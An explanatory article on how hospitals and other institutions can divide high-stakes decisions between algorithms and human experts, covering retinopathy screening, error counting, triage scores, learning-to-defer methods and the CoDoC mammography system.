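# Dividing high-stakes decisions between algorithms and human experts

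## What are the ways to divide a decision between an algorithm and an expert?

Hospitals, courts, banks and welfare agencies make high-stakes decisions, in which an error can seriously harm a person's health, liberty, income or family. For a long time trained professionals made these decisions alone. Many institutions now also have an algorithm for them, a computer program that takes in the facts of a case, such as one patient's scan or one defendant's bail hearing, and returns an answer or a probability. Developers usually train the program on thousands of past cases. Once the algorithm is roughly as accurate as the professionals, the institution has to decide how the two will share the cases.

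Screening for diabetic retinopathy shows the choices clearly. The disease, in which high blood sugar damages the retina at the back of the eye, is a leading cause of blindness. Doctors can treat it if they catch it early, so screening programmes photograph the eyes of people with diabetes. A grader places each photograph on a scale from 1 (no disease) to 5 (the most advanced disease). Doctors call the disease referable from grade 3 upwards, meaning that the patient needs a specialist, so the decision about each photograph is a yes or no on whether the disease is referable.

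*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) argued that predicting that answer is a separate problem from deciding who should handle the photograph. Suppose two algorithms each misjudge 40 photographs in 1,000. The first returns a probability near 50% for 100 photographs, which include all 40 of its errors. The second returns equally extreme probabilities whether it is right or wrong. A clinic with the first algorithm can send those 100 photographs to a doctor and automate the other 900 without error, while a clinic with the second cannot tell which photographs need the doctor.

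### Five arrangements for one photograph

In the oldest arrangement, the expert grades the photograph alone. Most of the United Kingdom still screens this way, although Scotland has used grading software since 2011. The UK National Screening Committee's *UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence* (2026) confirms that the committee does not currently recommend automated grading in the diabetic eye programme. The committee opened a consultation in May 2026 because of new evidence that some systems are as effective as human graders, according to *UK National Screening Committee consults on use of AI* (2026), a news item from the AOP, the British optometrists' association.

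Full automation is the opposite extreme. The software grades the photograph, and the patient gets a specialist appointment or an all-clear letter without anyone reviewing the grade first. Staff may audit a sample of results afterwards, but an audit improves only later decisions.

In an assisted decision, the expert decides on every photograph after seeing the software's output. That output might be a grade, a probability or a mark on a suspicious patch of retina.

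In triage, the software alone decides some photographs and experts concentrate on the rest. Passing a case from the software to an expert is called a deferral. Singapore's national programme adopted a version of triage after field trials. According to *Two Singapore public healthcare AI applications for national screening programs*, a system named SELENA+ took over all first-level grading, and a more skilled human grader reviews every photograph it flags. Singapore also tested full automation. The review *Artificial intelligence for telemedicine diabetic retinopathy screening* cites figures from Xie and colleagues, who put the yearly cost per patient at $77 with human graders, $66 with full automation and $62 with a mix of the two. The cost difference depended most on how often the automated model correctly cleared healthy eyes. These figures may not apply to other health systems.

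In the last arrangement, the expert and the algorithm both assess the same photograph, and one acts as a check on the other. If the algorithm is a second reader, it and the expert grade the photograph separately, and a fixed rule or a third person settles disagreements. If the expert has a veto, the algorithm's answer takes effect unless the expert intervenes first. The same product can be used in more than one arrangement. For example, *Action on diabetic macular oedema* mentions retinal software both as a filter before human grading and as a quality check on it.

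A second reader resembles an assisted decision, except that the expert judges independently of the algorithm. That independence seems to help, as *Beyond AI advice* (2026) found that accuracy was higher when people and AI judged separately and a rule combined their answers than with assisted decisions.

### What "human in the loop" leaves open

In public debate, people often reduce these options to full automation or a "human in the loop". Broadly, the latter phrase means any arrangement in which a person must or may act on a case before the decision takes effect. This includes assisted decisions, second reading, the veto and triage, though in triage it applies only to the deferred cases.

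Researchers also use "human in the loop" in narrower senses that conflict. In *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, Lubars and Tan (2019) use it only when the AI leads and a person confirms or helps. They call it "machine in the loop" when the person leads. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) use "human in the loop" whenever the process can't produce a decision without a person's contribution, regardless of who leads. So a doctor who decides with the software's advice is in the loop by Baum and Laux's definition but not by Lubars and Tan's. *Defining and Categorising Human-AI Interactions in Clinical Trials* (2026) divides the term into two categories, depending on whether the AI comes before or after the person.

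Baum and Laux compare required approval to a gate and an optional veto to a switch, and they describe the holder of a veto as "on the loop". If the expert is too busy to look at a patient's photograph, the result is held back when approval is required, but the software's answer goes out unexamined when the expert only has a veto.

Loose wording can also distort evidence about what people want. Lubars and Tan collected about 1,000 responses from online workers in the United States, covering 100 tasks from medical diagnosis to cleaning the house. No task drew an average preference for full automation, and respondents most often wanted the person to lead and the AI to assist. A headline announcing that the public wants a "human in the loop" would be right in the broad sense and wrong in the sense that Lubars and Tan give the phrase. (With about five responses per task, the survey is better evidence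 for the overall pattern than for any one task.)

The best arrangement may also differ from patient to patient. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) cites a finding by Dai and Singh that, for low-risk patients, AI worked best as a gatekeeper that screened them before a specialist did. For high-risk patients, it worked best as a second opinion after the specialist. For patients in between, where uncertainty was greatest, leaving AI out sometimes worked better than either. A general judgment about humans in the loop would miss these differences, and so would the common criticism that lawmakers add a human to correct a machine's faults, unless the critic specifies how the human and the machine share the decision.

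Naming how a decision is divided does not guarantee that the expert has any real influence. In *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) distinguish who performs a piece of work from who has authority over the result. They warn that approval risks becoming ceremonial unless the person who approves can inspect the evidence, ask for further checks and override the recommendation. They were writing about research teams, but the warning also applies to clinics.

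### Counting the errors

An institution has to count errors to compare arrangements, and how it counts them can change which arrangement looks best. Suppose the expert and the algorithm each grade 1,000 photographs, 100 of which show referable disease, and produce these invented results. "Healthy" here includes mild disease below the referral grade.

| | Diseased, referred | Diseased, missed | Healthy, referred | Healthy, cleared |
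|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 96 | 4 | 54 | 846 |
| Algorithm | 90 | 10 | 36 | 864 |

A missed disease is a false negative, and a needless referral is a false positive. Sensitivity is the share of diseased eyes that the grader refers, which is 96% for the expert and 90% for the algorithm. Specificity is the share of healthy eyes that the grader clears, which is 94% for the expert and 96% for the algorithm. Average error is the share of all cases that the grader gets wrong, which is 5.8% for the expert and 4.6% for the algorithm.

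The algorithm has the lower average error, but that measure counts a missed disease and a needless referral equally. If one missed disease does as much harm as *c* needless referrals, the expert's total harm is 4*c* + 54 and the algorithm's is 10*c* + 36. The totals are equal when *c* is 3, so anyone who thinks a missed disease is more than three times as bad as a needless referral should prefer the expert. An institution may also weigh errors by whether the algorithm or the expert made them. Raghu and colleagues allow for an extra penalty on the algorithm's mistakes, since people may find these harder to identify and correct.

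The algorithm's row in the table depends on the threshold the institution picks, because the software returns a probability and patients above the threshold get a referral. A lower threshold catches more disease but also sends more healthy people to specialists. Raghu and colleagues set theirs so that the algorithm referred as many patients as the doctors did, which kept the demand on specialists equal.

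We can use the same counts to work out which errors each arrangement can correct. In Singapore-style triage, a human grader would review the 126 photographs that the algorithm flags. The grader could prevent up to 36 needless referrals but could not catch the 10 cases of disease that the algorithm misses, because no person sees those photographs. If the algorithm is instead a second reader, and a patient is referred whenever either reader says so, at most 4 cases would be missed. There would be between 54 and 90 needless referrals, depending on how many false alarms the two readers share.

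Triage by probability also requires the algorithm to be calibrated, which means that its probabilities match frequencies. Of the photographs given a 70% probability of referable disease, about 70% should turn out to show it. Halving every probability would ruin calibration but leave the photographs in the same order, which can be enough for a yes-or-no decision. Triage depends on the probabilities themselves. If a clinic automates photographs on which it believes the software is 98% likely to be right, and the true figure is 90%, it will get five times as many errors as it planned for. Neural networks, the kind of algorithm used to read retinal photographs, are often poorly calibrated, and Raghu and colleagues had to build a correction before they could compare the software's chance of error with a doctor's.

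All of these measures require a reference standard, the answer that counts as correct. In the Raghu study, many doctors graded each test photograph separately, and a group of doctors then discussed it and agreed on one grade. That grade is a stand-in for the actual disease. If the group is wrong, a correct grade from someone else is counted as an error.

### From kinds of task to single cases

Research on dividing work between people and machines grew out of aviation. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts (1951) and nine other psychologists considered what people and machines should each do in air traffic control. They listed six abilities in which people surpassed the machines of the day, including perceiving patterns, improvising and exercising judgement, and five in which machines were better, including speed, routine repetition and computation.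 The psychologists cautioned that they could not foresee what later machines would do. Their caution was justified, since a retinal algorithm can now perceive patterns, which they had listed as a human strength. They also thought people were poor monitors, prone to boredom and inattention, and proposed that machines should monitor people instead, which is an early argument against relying on an expert's veto.

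Fitts's list divides work by type of task. Reading retinal photographs is one task, so under the list either the algorithm or the expert would do it for every patient. The list has lasted so long that *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (2014) examined the reasons.

Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, later replaced the either-or choice with a scale. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, described ten levels of automation for remote-controlled underwater vehicles, and the levels came to be used far beyond that field. As Baum and Laux recount it, at level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999)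 explains that researchers took up intermediate levels partly to keep operators involved and aware of the situation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, refined the scale by separating four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A clinic could automate the search for damaged blood vessels and let a doctor decide whether to refer the patient. An essay from the STS Roundtable objects that a single scale assumes more automation must mean less human control. It also quotes Sheridan's surprise that the levels "have been taken more seriously than were expected".

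A level of automation usually applies to a whole function, although some researchers designed systems that shift control as the operator's workload changes. Dividing the work photograph by photograph became practical once algorithms returned a usable estimate of their own error with each answer. Probabilities of 99% and 55% may both lead to a referral, but if the algorithm is calibrated, the chance of a mistake is 1% in the first case and 45% in the second. The debate over clinical and statistical prediction, which the psychologist Paul Meehl opened in the 1950s, had mostly concerned which method was more accurate overall. Raghu and colleagues instead estimated the doctors' and the algorithm's error on each photograph, and found that splitting the photographs between them beat full automation even though the algorithm beat the doctors on average.

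## Why can the better average performer be the wrong choice for some cases?

An average error rate combines cases of very different difficulty. An algorithm can beat doctors on average by doing much better on many routine cases and slightly worse on a few unusual ones. If a clinic automates everything because of that average, the algorithm also decides the few cases that doctors would have judged better. Raghu and colleagues measured how often doctors do better than the algorithm at reading eye photographs for diabetic retinopathy, and whether a clinic could identify those photographs in advance. This was a demanding test because earlier research with largely the same data had shown a neural network outperforming eye doctors overall.

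### The photographs, the network and the doctors

A neural network learns from examples by adjusting millions of internal numbers until its output is close to the answers supplied with those examples. Here the examples were photographs of the retina, most of them graded by one to three doctors working separately. The researchers trained the network to reproduce the spread of those grades. If three doctors gave a photograph grades of 2, 3 and 3, the target was a probability of one third for grade 2 and two thirds for grade 3. For a new photograph, the network gives a probability for each of the five grades, and the sum for grades 3, 4 and 5 is the probability of referable disease.

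Grades from so few doctors are unreliable for testing. *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2018) reported that on more than 20% of the photographs in a similar collection, some doctors' grades called for referral and others' did not. The 2019 study therefore tested on the much smaller set of photographs with agreed, or "adjudicated", grades. In the procedure described in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three retina specialists grade every photograph alone, then review each one on which they differ until all three accept the same grade.

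The team also kept the individual grades for each test photograph, typically more than ten. They could use these to measure how often doctors got a particular photograph wrong and to simulate what would happen if two, three or more doctors read it.

### The optimisation problem and the triage score

Raghu and colleagues wrote the division of work as a minimisation problem. Let *g(x)* be the algorithm's error on photograph *x*, and let *f(x, k)* be the doctors' error on it when they spend *k* units of effort, such as *k* separate readings. The clinic divides its *N* photographs into a set *S* that the algorithm decides alone and a set *T* that goes to doctors. It also chooses an amount of effort, *kₓ*, for each photograph in *T*. The aim is to make this total as small as possible:

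(sum of *g(x)* over *S*) + (sum of *f(x, kₓ)* over *T*)

The efforts in *T* may add up to no more than a budget *B*, the number of readings the clinic can provide. Full automation puts every photograph in *S*, for the algorithm, while the oldest arrangement puts them all in *T*, for doctors. Full automation is the best solution only if doctors would not make fewer errors than the algorithm on any group of photographs, even with the whole budget spent on that group. Comparing the average performance of doctors and the algorithm cannot establish this.

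An exact solution would require knowing how far the doctors' error on every photograph falls with each extra reading. Nobody knows that, so the team simplified. They fixed the share of photographs to automate, α, and divided the readings equally among the rest, so that each photograph in *T* gets *k* = *B* / ((1 − α)*N*) readings. Now suppose the clinic starts from full automation and hands the photographs in *T* back to the doctors. The total error changes by:

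sum over *T* of [*f(x, k)* − *g(x)*]

The difference in the brackets is the triage score, the estimated human error on a case minus the estimated algorithmic error. A negative score means doctors should do better on that photograph. The total is lowest when the doctors get the photographs with the lowest scores and the algorithm gets those with the highest. The clinic then repeats the calculation for other values of α and keeps the one that gives the lowest total. It can't automate every photograph with a positive score, because the score depends on *k*, and *k* rises when doctors have fewer photographs to read.

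### Estimating each side's error

The doctors' error on a photograph was the share of them who made the wrong referral decision, judged against the agreed grade. If 3 of 12 doctors were wrong, the error was 25%. The algorithm gave only one answer per photograph and was poorly calibrated, so the team ran a simulation of 2,000 rounds to correct the calibration and measure its error. In each round, they drew one doctor's grade at random for every photograph, counted the referrals, and had the algorithm refer the same number of photographs, starting with those to which it gave the highest probabilities. The algorithm's error on a photograph was the share of rounds in which it made the wrong decision.

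A clinic deciding who should read a photograph has no agreed grade for it, so the team also trained two small networks to predict errors from the main network's internal summary of the image. The first predicted whether the main network's decision would match the doctors' combined decision, and the second predicted whether doctors would disagree. To train the second, the researchers split each photograph's grades into two halves and checked whether both halves led to the same decision. Disagreement is an imperfect substitute for error, because a photograph that every doctor misreads in the same way produces no disagreement.

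Raghu and colleagues showed in 2018 why the main network's own probabilities can give a wrong estimate of how much doctors will disagree. Suppose two equally large groups of patients have photographs that look the same, but the doctors also see medical histories, which lead them to refer everyone in one group and no one in the other. The doctors never disagree. A network given only the photographs puts the chance of referral at 50%, which looks like the greatest possible disagreement, but a network trained to predict disagreement directly would predict none. In the researchers' tests, the direct method ranked photographs by difficulty about as well as grades from five doctors would have, compared with four doctors for the method based on referral probabilities.

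### What the division achieved

Doctors alone were wrong on roughly 5.5% of the test photographs, and full automation was wrong on 4%. The best division of the photographs between doctors and the algorithm lowered the error rate to about 3.5%, even though doctors had the lower chance of error on only about 5% of the photographs.

Raghu and colleagues found that triage beat both extremes in each set-up they tested. The result held whether the budget allowed one, two or three readings per photograph, and whether a referral needed half of the doctors' votes or fewer. It also held when the algorithm's answer counted as an extra vote on the photographs that went to doctors.

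### Two sources of gain

The improvement has two sources, which are easier to see in an example with the same totals. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 photographs and enough doctors to read each one once.

| Errors | 900 easy photographs | 100 hard photographs | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Doctors, one reading each | 31 | 24 | 55 |

The algorithm is far better overall, but the doctors are slightly better on the hard photographs. If the clinic automates the easy photographs and gives doctors the hard ones, it makes 15 errors on the easy ones and 24 on the hard ones. The total of 39 is one fewer than under full automation, and this improvement comes entirely from differences between cases.

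The doctors now have 900 readings to spare. If the clinic uses them all on the hard photographs, each gets ten readings instead of one. Suppose this cuts the doctors' errors on these photographs from 24 to 20. The total then falls from 39 to 35. The clinic could instead accept the 39 errors and save nine tenths of its doctors' reading time, which may suit a clinic that is short of staff.

Triage can make sense even when the algorithm makes fewer errors than a single doctor on both easy and hard photographs, because leaving the easy ones to the algorithm gives doctors time to read each hard one more than once. For example, the algorithm might make 25 errors on the hard photographs, and doctors 26 with one reading each. Triage would still produce fewer errors than the algorithm alone if ten readings of each hard photograph brought the doctors' errors below 25.

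Evidence from Krause and colleagues suggests that a drop from 24 errors to 20 is a cautious assumption. Individual ophthalmologists in their study missed about a quarter of the photographs with referable disease, while the majority decision of three ophthalmologists missed 16%. Voting helps when each doctor is more likely to be right than wrong, but when most doctors would misread a photograph, adding votes makes a wrong majority more likely. The majority decision of the three retina specialists missed 25 of 210 photographs with referable disease, and the specialists found these only when they discussed their disagreements. A clinic with time to spare on hard photographs might therefore do better to have its doctors discuss them than to collect more separate grades.

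### When an algorithm's errors count for more

Raghu and colleagues allow for an extra penalty on the algorithm's mistakes by multiplying its errors in the total by a weight, λ. If the only choice is between full automation and doctors alone, a large enough weight rules out the algorithm. In the invented example, the two options have equal totals when λ is 55 ÷ 40, or about 1.4, so doctors alone are the better choice at any higher weight.

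Suppose 400 of the easy photographs are so clear that the algorithm makes no errors on them, while the doctors make 8 through tiredness or haste. If the clinic automates just those 400, only the doctors' 47 errors on the other photographs remain. The table gives the weighted total for each plan.

| Plan | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors read everything once | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Full automation | 40 | 80 | 200 |
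| Automate 900, all readings on the other 100 | 35 | 50 | 95 |
| Automate only the 400 error-free photographs | 47 | 47 | 47 |

Automating only the 400 photographs beats using doctors alone whatever the weight λ on algorithmic errors, because the algorithm makes no errors on them. It also beats automating all 900 easy photographs when λ is above 1.8. A strong dislike of algorithmic errors is therefore a reason to automate fewer cases, but not necessarily to automate none. Having 400 fewer photographs to read could also help doctors make fewer errors on the rest, but the table doesn't include this effect.

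Raghu and colleagues found error-free groups of this kind in their test photographs. They first ranked the photographs by the network's own uncertainty, using the formula *m*(1 − *m*), where *m* is the probability of referable disease. The result is highest, at 0.25, when *m* is 50%, and close to zero when *m* is near 0% or 100%. The algorithm made no errors on the 35% of photographs with the lowest uncertainty. When the team ranked the photographs with their two error-predicting networks instead, the error-free share rose to 44%. (The simple formula also worked for triage as a whole, where it beat both full automation and doctors alone, though by less than the two networks did.)

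A clinic couldn't take these percentages as a guarantee, because it has to choose its cut-off beforehand. The researchers knew the agreed grades, so they could see how far down the ranking the first error appeared. Also, an algorithm that makes no errors on 400 test photographs could plausibly have done so by chance, with a true error rate as high as three in 400. At that rate, it would make three errors against the doctors' eight, and automating those photographs would stop being worthwhile once λ passed about 2.7. Automation is the better choice at any weight only if its true error rate is zero, which no finite test can show.

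### How far to trust the result

The study was retrospective, using grades that doctors had already given, and no patient's care depended on the outcome. The researchers represented more effort on a photograph by counting more of those grades, so a clinic can learn little from the result about how one doctor would do with ten times as long to look, or after a morning of only hard photographs. They also tried many values of α on the test photographs, so the 3.5% comes from the best division they found in hindsight. This is a modest worry, since a range of values beat both extremes.

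A deeper problem is that the reference standard consists of doctors' agreement. Krause and colleagues report from their specialists' discussions that dust on the lens could look like disease, and a tiny bulge in a blood vessel could look like a small bleed. Telling a bulge from a bleed can decide whether disease is graded as mild or moderate. The official definitions left grey areas, so the specialists refined them as they went along, and said afterwards that they had worked more precisely than in everyday practice. Some of the errors counted against individual doctors may therefore be reasonable readings of a vague boundary. The standard also can't count missed disease as an error if the disease doesn't show in a photograph. Doctors generally need a scan or a stereoscopic image to diagnose swelling at the centre of the retina properly, for example.

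The largest gap in the results was between ranking the photographs by measured errors, using the agreed grades, and ranking them by predicted errors. Triage did much better with the measured ranking. Raghu and colleagues concluded that better predictions of who will err might improve care more than further small gains in diagnostic accuracy. That is plausible, but the measured ranking overstates the possible gain, because the team used the same pool of grades to rank the photographs and to score the doctors. The ranking therefore also sent doctors some photographs that they had graded correctly only by luck, and no prediction could reproduce that part of the gain.

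The team repeated the analysis on a second set of photographs, which had many individual grades but no agreed one. They used half of each photograph's grades as the reference standard and the other half to represent the doctors. Triage again beat using the algorithm alone and doctors alone, and doctors were better than the algorithm on about 10% of the photographs. However, the algorithm's overall error was about 10%, compared with 4% on the first set, and the error-free groups were smaller. In one of three training runs, the error-predicting network placed two of the algorithm's mistakes among the safest photographs, which cut the error-free share from 24% to 10%. The noisier reference standard may explain part of this, since some of the algorithm's apparent errors could be mistakes in the standard. Even so, a clinic that had promised its patients an error-free group would have failed to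 keep that promise because of those two photographs.

### Whether later studies found the same pattern

The error rates are out of date, since they describe one network and one group of doctors from 2019 or earlier, and some retinal devices now work without a doctor. If an algorithm improved until doctors could not beat it on any group of photographs, even by spending all their time on that group, the solution to the same optimisation problem would be full automation. The case for dividing decisions now depends on whether algorithms and doctors still make different errors, and whether anyone can predict which of them will err.

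The accuracy of automated screening for diabetic eye disease still varies a great deal between cases. Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues tested eight commercial systems on photographs from about 200,000 screening visits in London (*Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, 2025). The systems' sensitivity ranged from 95.8% to 99.5% for the most advanced retinopathy, but from 79.5% to 98.3% for mild retinopathy with disease at the centre of the retina, which also needs a referral. The systems wrongly flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of patients with no visible disease. The best division of work between software and human experts therefore depends heavily on which system a clinic buys.

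Human accuracy also varied, partly with the patient's age, which a clinic knows in advance. Among patients with active disease of the most advanced kind, the first human grader correctly flagged 99.4% of those under 30 but only 91.7% of those aged 75 or over. The true figures may be lower, because Rudnicka and colleagues used the final human grade as the reference standard, and a second grader checked only one in ten of the cases where the first saw no disease. The study supports the idea that errors differ between cases, but it compared the systems with human graders and did not measure the accuracy of the two working together.

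In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested a chest X-ray algorithm that was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists in their experiment, but the radiologists did better on cases where the algorithm's predictions were uncertain.

People and AI models make different mistakes, but using those differences to reduce errors has proved difficult. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ et al., 2026) compared people with AI models on 3,957 questions, all from outside medicine, including whether a statement was true and whether an AI system's plan was safe. Three people answered each question, and their most common answer was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for one of the models. The people were right and the model wrong on 12.7% of the questions, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. Always choosing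 the side that was right would have raised accuracy to 78.0%.

The rules that Shi and colleagues tested for choosing between the two answers captured almost none of the gain that a perfect chooser would achieve. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-model pairing, even the best rule for each combination was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the better side alone. The shortfall resembles the gap between measured and predicted errors in the retinal study, but here it eliminated the whole gain. Two features of the study make this result less discouraging. The people were online workers, not experts in the subjects, and a perfect chooser sets an inflated standard, since it would score 75% even with two people who answered yes-or-no questions by tossing coins.

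Some differences between human and AI performance follow a pattern that a better rule for dividing cases might use. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that, in one set of factual questions, people succeeded on those that a single search could answer, while AI did well on those that took several steps.

Medical evidence for learned deferral rules, which are trained to decide who handles each case, is also mixed. In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) tested deferral on 324 chest X-rays read by real radiologists. The algorithm was 92.0% accurate and the radiologists 91.9%. A rule that divided the cases between them reached 92.0%, no better than the algorithm alone. Plain deferral outperformed both the algorithm and the human experts on two larger datasets, but the researchers had simulated the algorithm's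 answers in those tests.

Accuracy on the 324 X-rays rose to 97.5% when Sun and colleagues gave the rule a third option, sending a case to radiologists who could see the algorithm's answer. The rule did equally well when its only input about each case was the disease the radiologist was looking for. The gain therefore seems to have come from differences between diseases, which a hospital could handle with a fixed policy, rather than from identifying the individual patients the algorithm would get wrong.

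## How can a system tell which cases to hand to an expert?

When a patient's scan arrives, nobody knows whether the algorithm or the expert will read it correctly, so any rule for dividing cases must rely on estimates. The simplest rule uses only the algorithm's confidence in its own answer. A better rule also uses an estimate of the expert's accuracy on the same case. The most demanding methods train the algorithm on past cases labeled with both the expert's answer and the correct one.

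### A threshold on the algorithm's confidence

With a confidence threshold, the algorithm decides the cases in which its most likely answer is probable enough and hands the rest to an expert. A clinic might let the software clear every photograph with less than a 3% chance of referable disease, refer every one above 90%, and send those in between to a doctor. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, trace the method to Chow, who in 1970 studied algorithms that may decline to answer for a fixed penalty. If the penalty for declining is *c*, as a fraction of the penalty for an error, the algorithm should answer only when it is at least 1 − *c* confident. With a penalty of 0.1, it should hand over every case in which its confidence is below 90%. In selective prediction, a closely related method, the institution limits the share of cases that the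 algorithm may hand over instead of setting a penalty.

A confidence threshold is easy to adopt because it requires no data about experts. In *Human–machine partnership with artificial intelligence for chest radiograph diagnosis*, an algorithm gave confident answers about pneumonia for over half of the test X-rays, and a group of radiologists decided the others. The combination was more accurate than the radiologists or the algorithm alone.

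The method works only if higher confidence goes with higher accuracy. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) shows that raising the threshold never lowers accuracy on the automated cases if and only if no band of scores is more accurate than the scores above it. Suppose an algorithm is right on 95% of the cases it scores between 0.90 and 0.95, but on only 92% of those it scores higher, perhaps because one scanner produces misleading images. A clinic that raised its threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 would then automate fewer cases and get a larger share of them wrong. Clinics can check past cases for such bands before adopting a threshold.

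### The optimal rule

Even a reliable confidence score doesn't measure how well the expert would do on a case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of an algorithm that is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. A confidence threshold would send these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the patients are better off with the algorithm. Madras and colleagues proposed that the algorithm should adapt to the expert's strengths and weaknesses, and called this "learning to defer". They also proved that learning to defer reduces to a method like Chow's when the expert does equally well on every case.

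Mozannar and Sontag worked out the rule that minimises errors. Let *a* be the algorithm's chance of being right on a case, *e* the expert's chance, and *c* the cost of asking the expert, again as a fraction of the cost of an error. The system should defer when

*e* − *c* > *a*

If asking the expert is free, this means deferring every case with a negative triage score. The expert may use facts that the algorithm lacks, but the rule needs only *e*, how often the expert is right on cases the system can't tell apart.

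The table applies the rule to four invented kinds of case, with a cost of 0.05. The expert is right on about 82% of cases overall, so someone who assumed the expert was equally accurate on every case would set a confidence threshold of 0.77 (0.82 minus the cost).

| Kind of case | Algorithm's chance of being right | Expert's chance of being right | Who decides with a 0.77 threshold | Who decides under the optimal rule |
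|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.90 | Algorithm | Expert |
| B | 0.60 | 0.55 | Expert | Algorithm |
| C | 0.60 | 0.85 | Expert | Expert |
| D | 0.97 | 0.99 | Algorithm | Algorithm |

The system should defer in case A, because the expert's 0.90 minus the 0.05 cost is 0.85, above the algorithm's 0.80. In case B, the algorithm is unsure, but the expert would do worse even before subtracting the cost. With 100 patients of each kind, the threshold gets 317 right and the optimal rule gets 332, each with 200 expert readings. A higher threshold that also sent the A cases to the expert would get 327 right and need 300 readings.

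The rule treats all errors as equally bad. Mozannar and Sontag's general version compares the expected harm from the algorithm's decision with the expected harm from the expert's decision plus the cost of consulting the expert.

### Separate predictions or joint training

The most direct way to apply the rule is to estimate *a* and *e* separately, much as Raghu and colleagues did with their two error-predicting networks. Mozannar and Sontag agree that separate estimates lead to the optimal rule if the models are flexible enough and have enough data. But they object that the diagnostic algorithm learns nothing about the expert, and so may use its limited capacity on cases the expert will handle anyway.

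They illustrate this with two groups of patients. The expert is always right about the larger group, whose cases are too complicated for a simple algorithm. The algorithm can easily handle the smaller group if it is fitted to that group alone. If it is trained on everyone, without regard to the expert, it has to fit both groups at once and may do badly on both. If it is trained together with the deferral rule, it can be fitted to the smaller group and leave the rest to the expert. One drawback, which the example does not include, is that a hospital could not fall back on such a specialised algorithm when the expert was away.

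For each past case, joint training requires the facts the algorithm will use, the correct answer and the expert's answer. Hospitals often have the first two, but the expert's answer may not be independent if the expert saw other people's answers first.

### Why training needs a substitute for the rule

Developers can't train a network directly on the number of wrong decisions. Training proceeds in many tiny steps, each in a direction that reduces the error. A tiny step usually changes no decisions, so the number of wrong ones stays the same and can't be used to tell which direction is better. When a step does move a case from the algorithm to the expert, or change a decision from yes to no, the number jumps. Trying every possible combination of decisions would take far too long.

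Researchers therefore use a surrogate loss, a penalty that falls smoothly as the network improves. Mozannar and Sontag built theirs by treating "ask the expert" as one more possible answer. For a yes-or-no question, the network divides 100% among "yes", "no" and "ask". On each training case, the penalty falls as the network gives a larger share to the correct answer. It also falls as the share for "ask" grows, but only if the expert was right about that case.

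The penalty is lowest on average when the three shares are proportional to each option's chance of being right. In case A, those chances are 0.80 for the algorithm's preferred answer, 0.20 for the opposite answer and 0.90 for the expert. Dividing each by their total of 1.90 gives shares of 42%, 11% and 47%, so "ask" has the largest share and the system defers. In case B, the chances are 0.60, 0.40 and 0.55, which give shares of 39%, 26% and 35%, so the algorithm's answer stands. (These figures leave out the cost of asking, which developers can add to the penalty.)

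A surrogate is called consistent if minimising it leads to the same decisions as the optimal rule. This guarantee assumes a network that can represent any rule. *Who Should Predict? (2023)* offers a surrogate with a guarantee for limited families of models, provided that some rule in the family makes no errors. Few medical tasks are likely to meet that condition, since good doctors and good algorithms sometimes misread the same scan. Developers therefore still need to test a trained deferral rule on new cases, even when its surrogate has a mathematical guarantee.

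### CoDoC, a deferral system for existing medical software

A hospital that buys diagnostic software usually can't retrain it, because regulators approve a fixed version and the manufacturer keeps the inner workings private. Researchers at Google and DeepMind designed CoDoC, short for Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow, for this situation. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, explain that for each past case it needs only the software's score between 0 and 1, the clinician's opinion, and whether the patient turned out to have the disease, so it doesn't need the image.

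For each score the software can give, CoDoC estimates whether the software or the clinicians did better on past cases. Typically the software's answer stands when the score is very low or very high, and a clinician decides the cases in between. The cut-offs depend on the clinicians' accuracy as well as the software's, unlike an ordinary confidence threshold. In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) smoothed the estimates across neighbouring scores. Without smoothing, many cut-offs can fit a small set of past cases equally well, and some will do badly on new patients. Smoothing helped when there were fewer than 1,000 cases to learn from, but made almost no difference with large datasets.

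The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women at two screening centres in England, where two readers examine each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. In a simulation, CoDoC automated some cases and sent the rest through this process. It found as many cancers as the usual process, while readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman and recalls for further tests fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women. The researchers report a 25% reduction in false positives, but their specificities, 96.1% for the usual process and 96.9% with CoDoC, imply a reduction closer to 20%.

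The team also tested CoDoC on mammograms from a New York hospital, with software from different developers. Specificity was 90.9%, compared with 84.5% for radiologists alone, and sensitivity was the same. Radiologists had to read only about half of the mammograms. But the test set included only about 30 cancers, so one more missed cancer would have lowered sensitivity by more than three percentage points.

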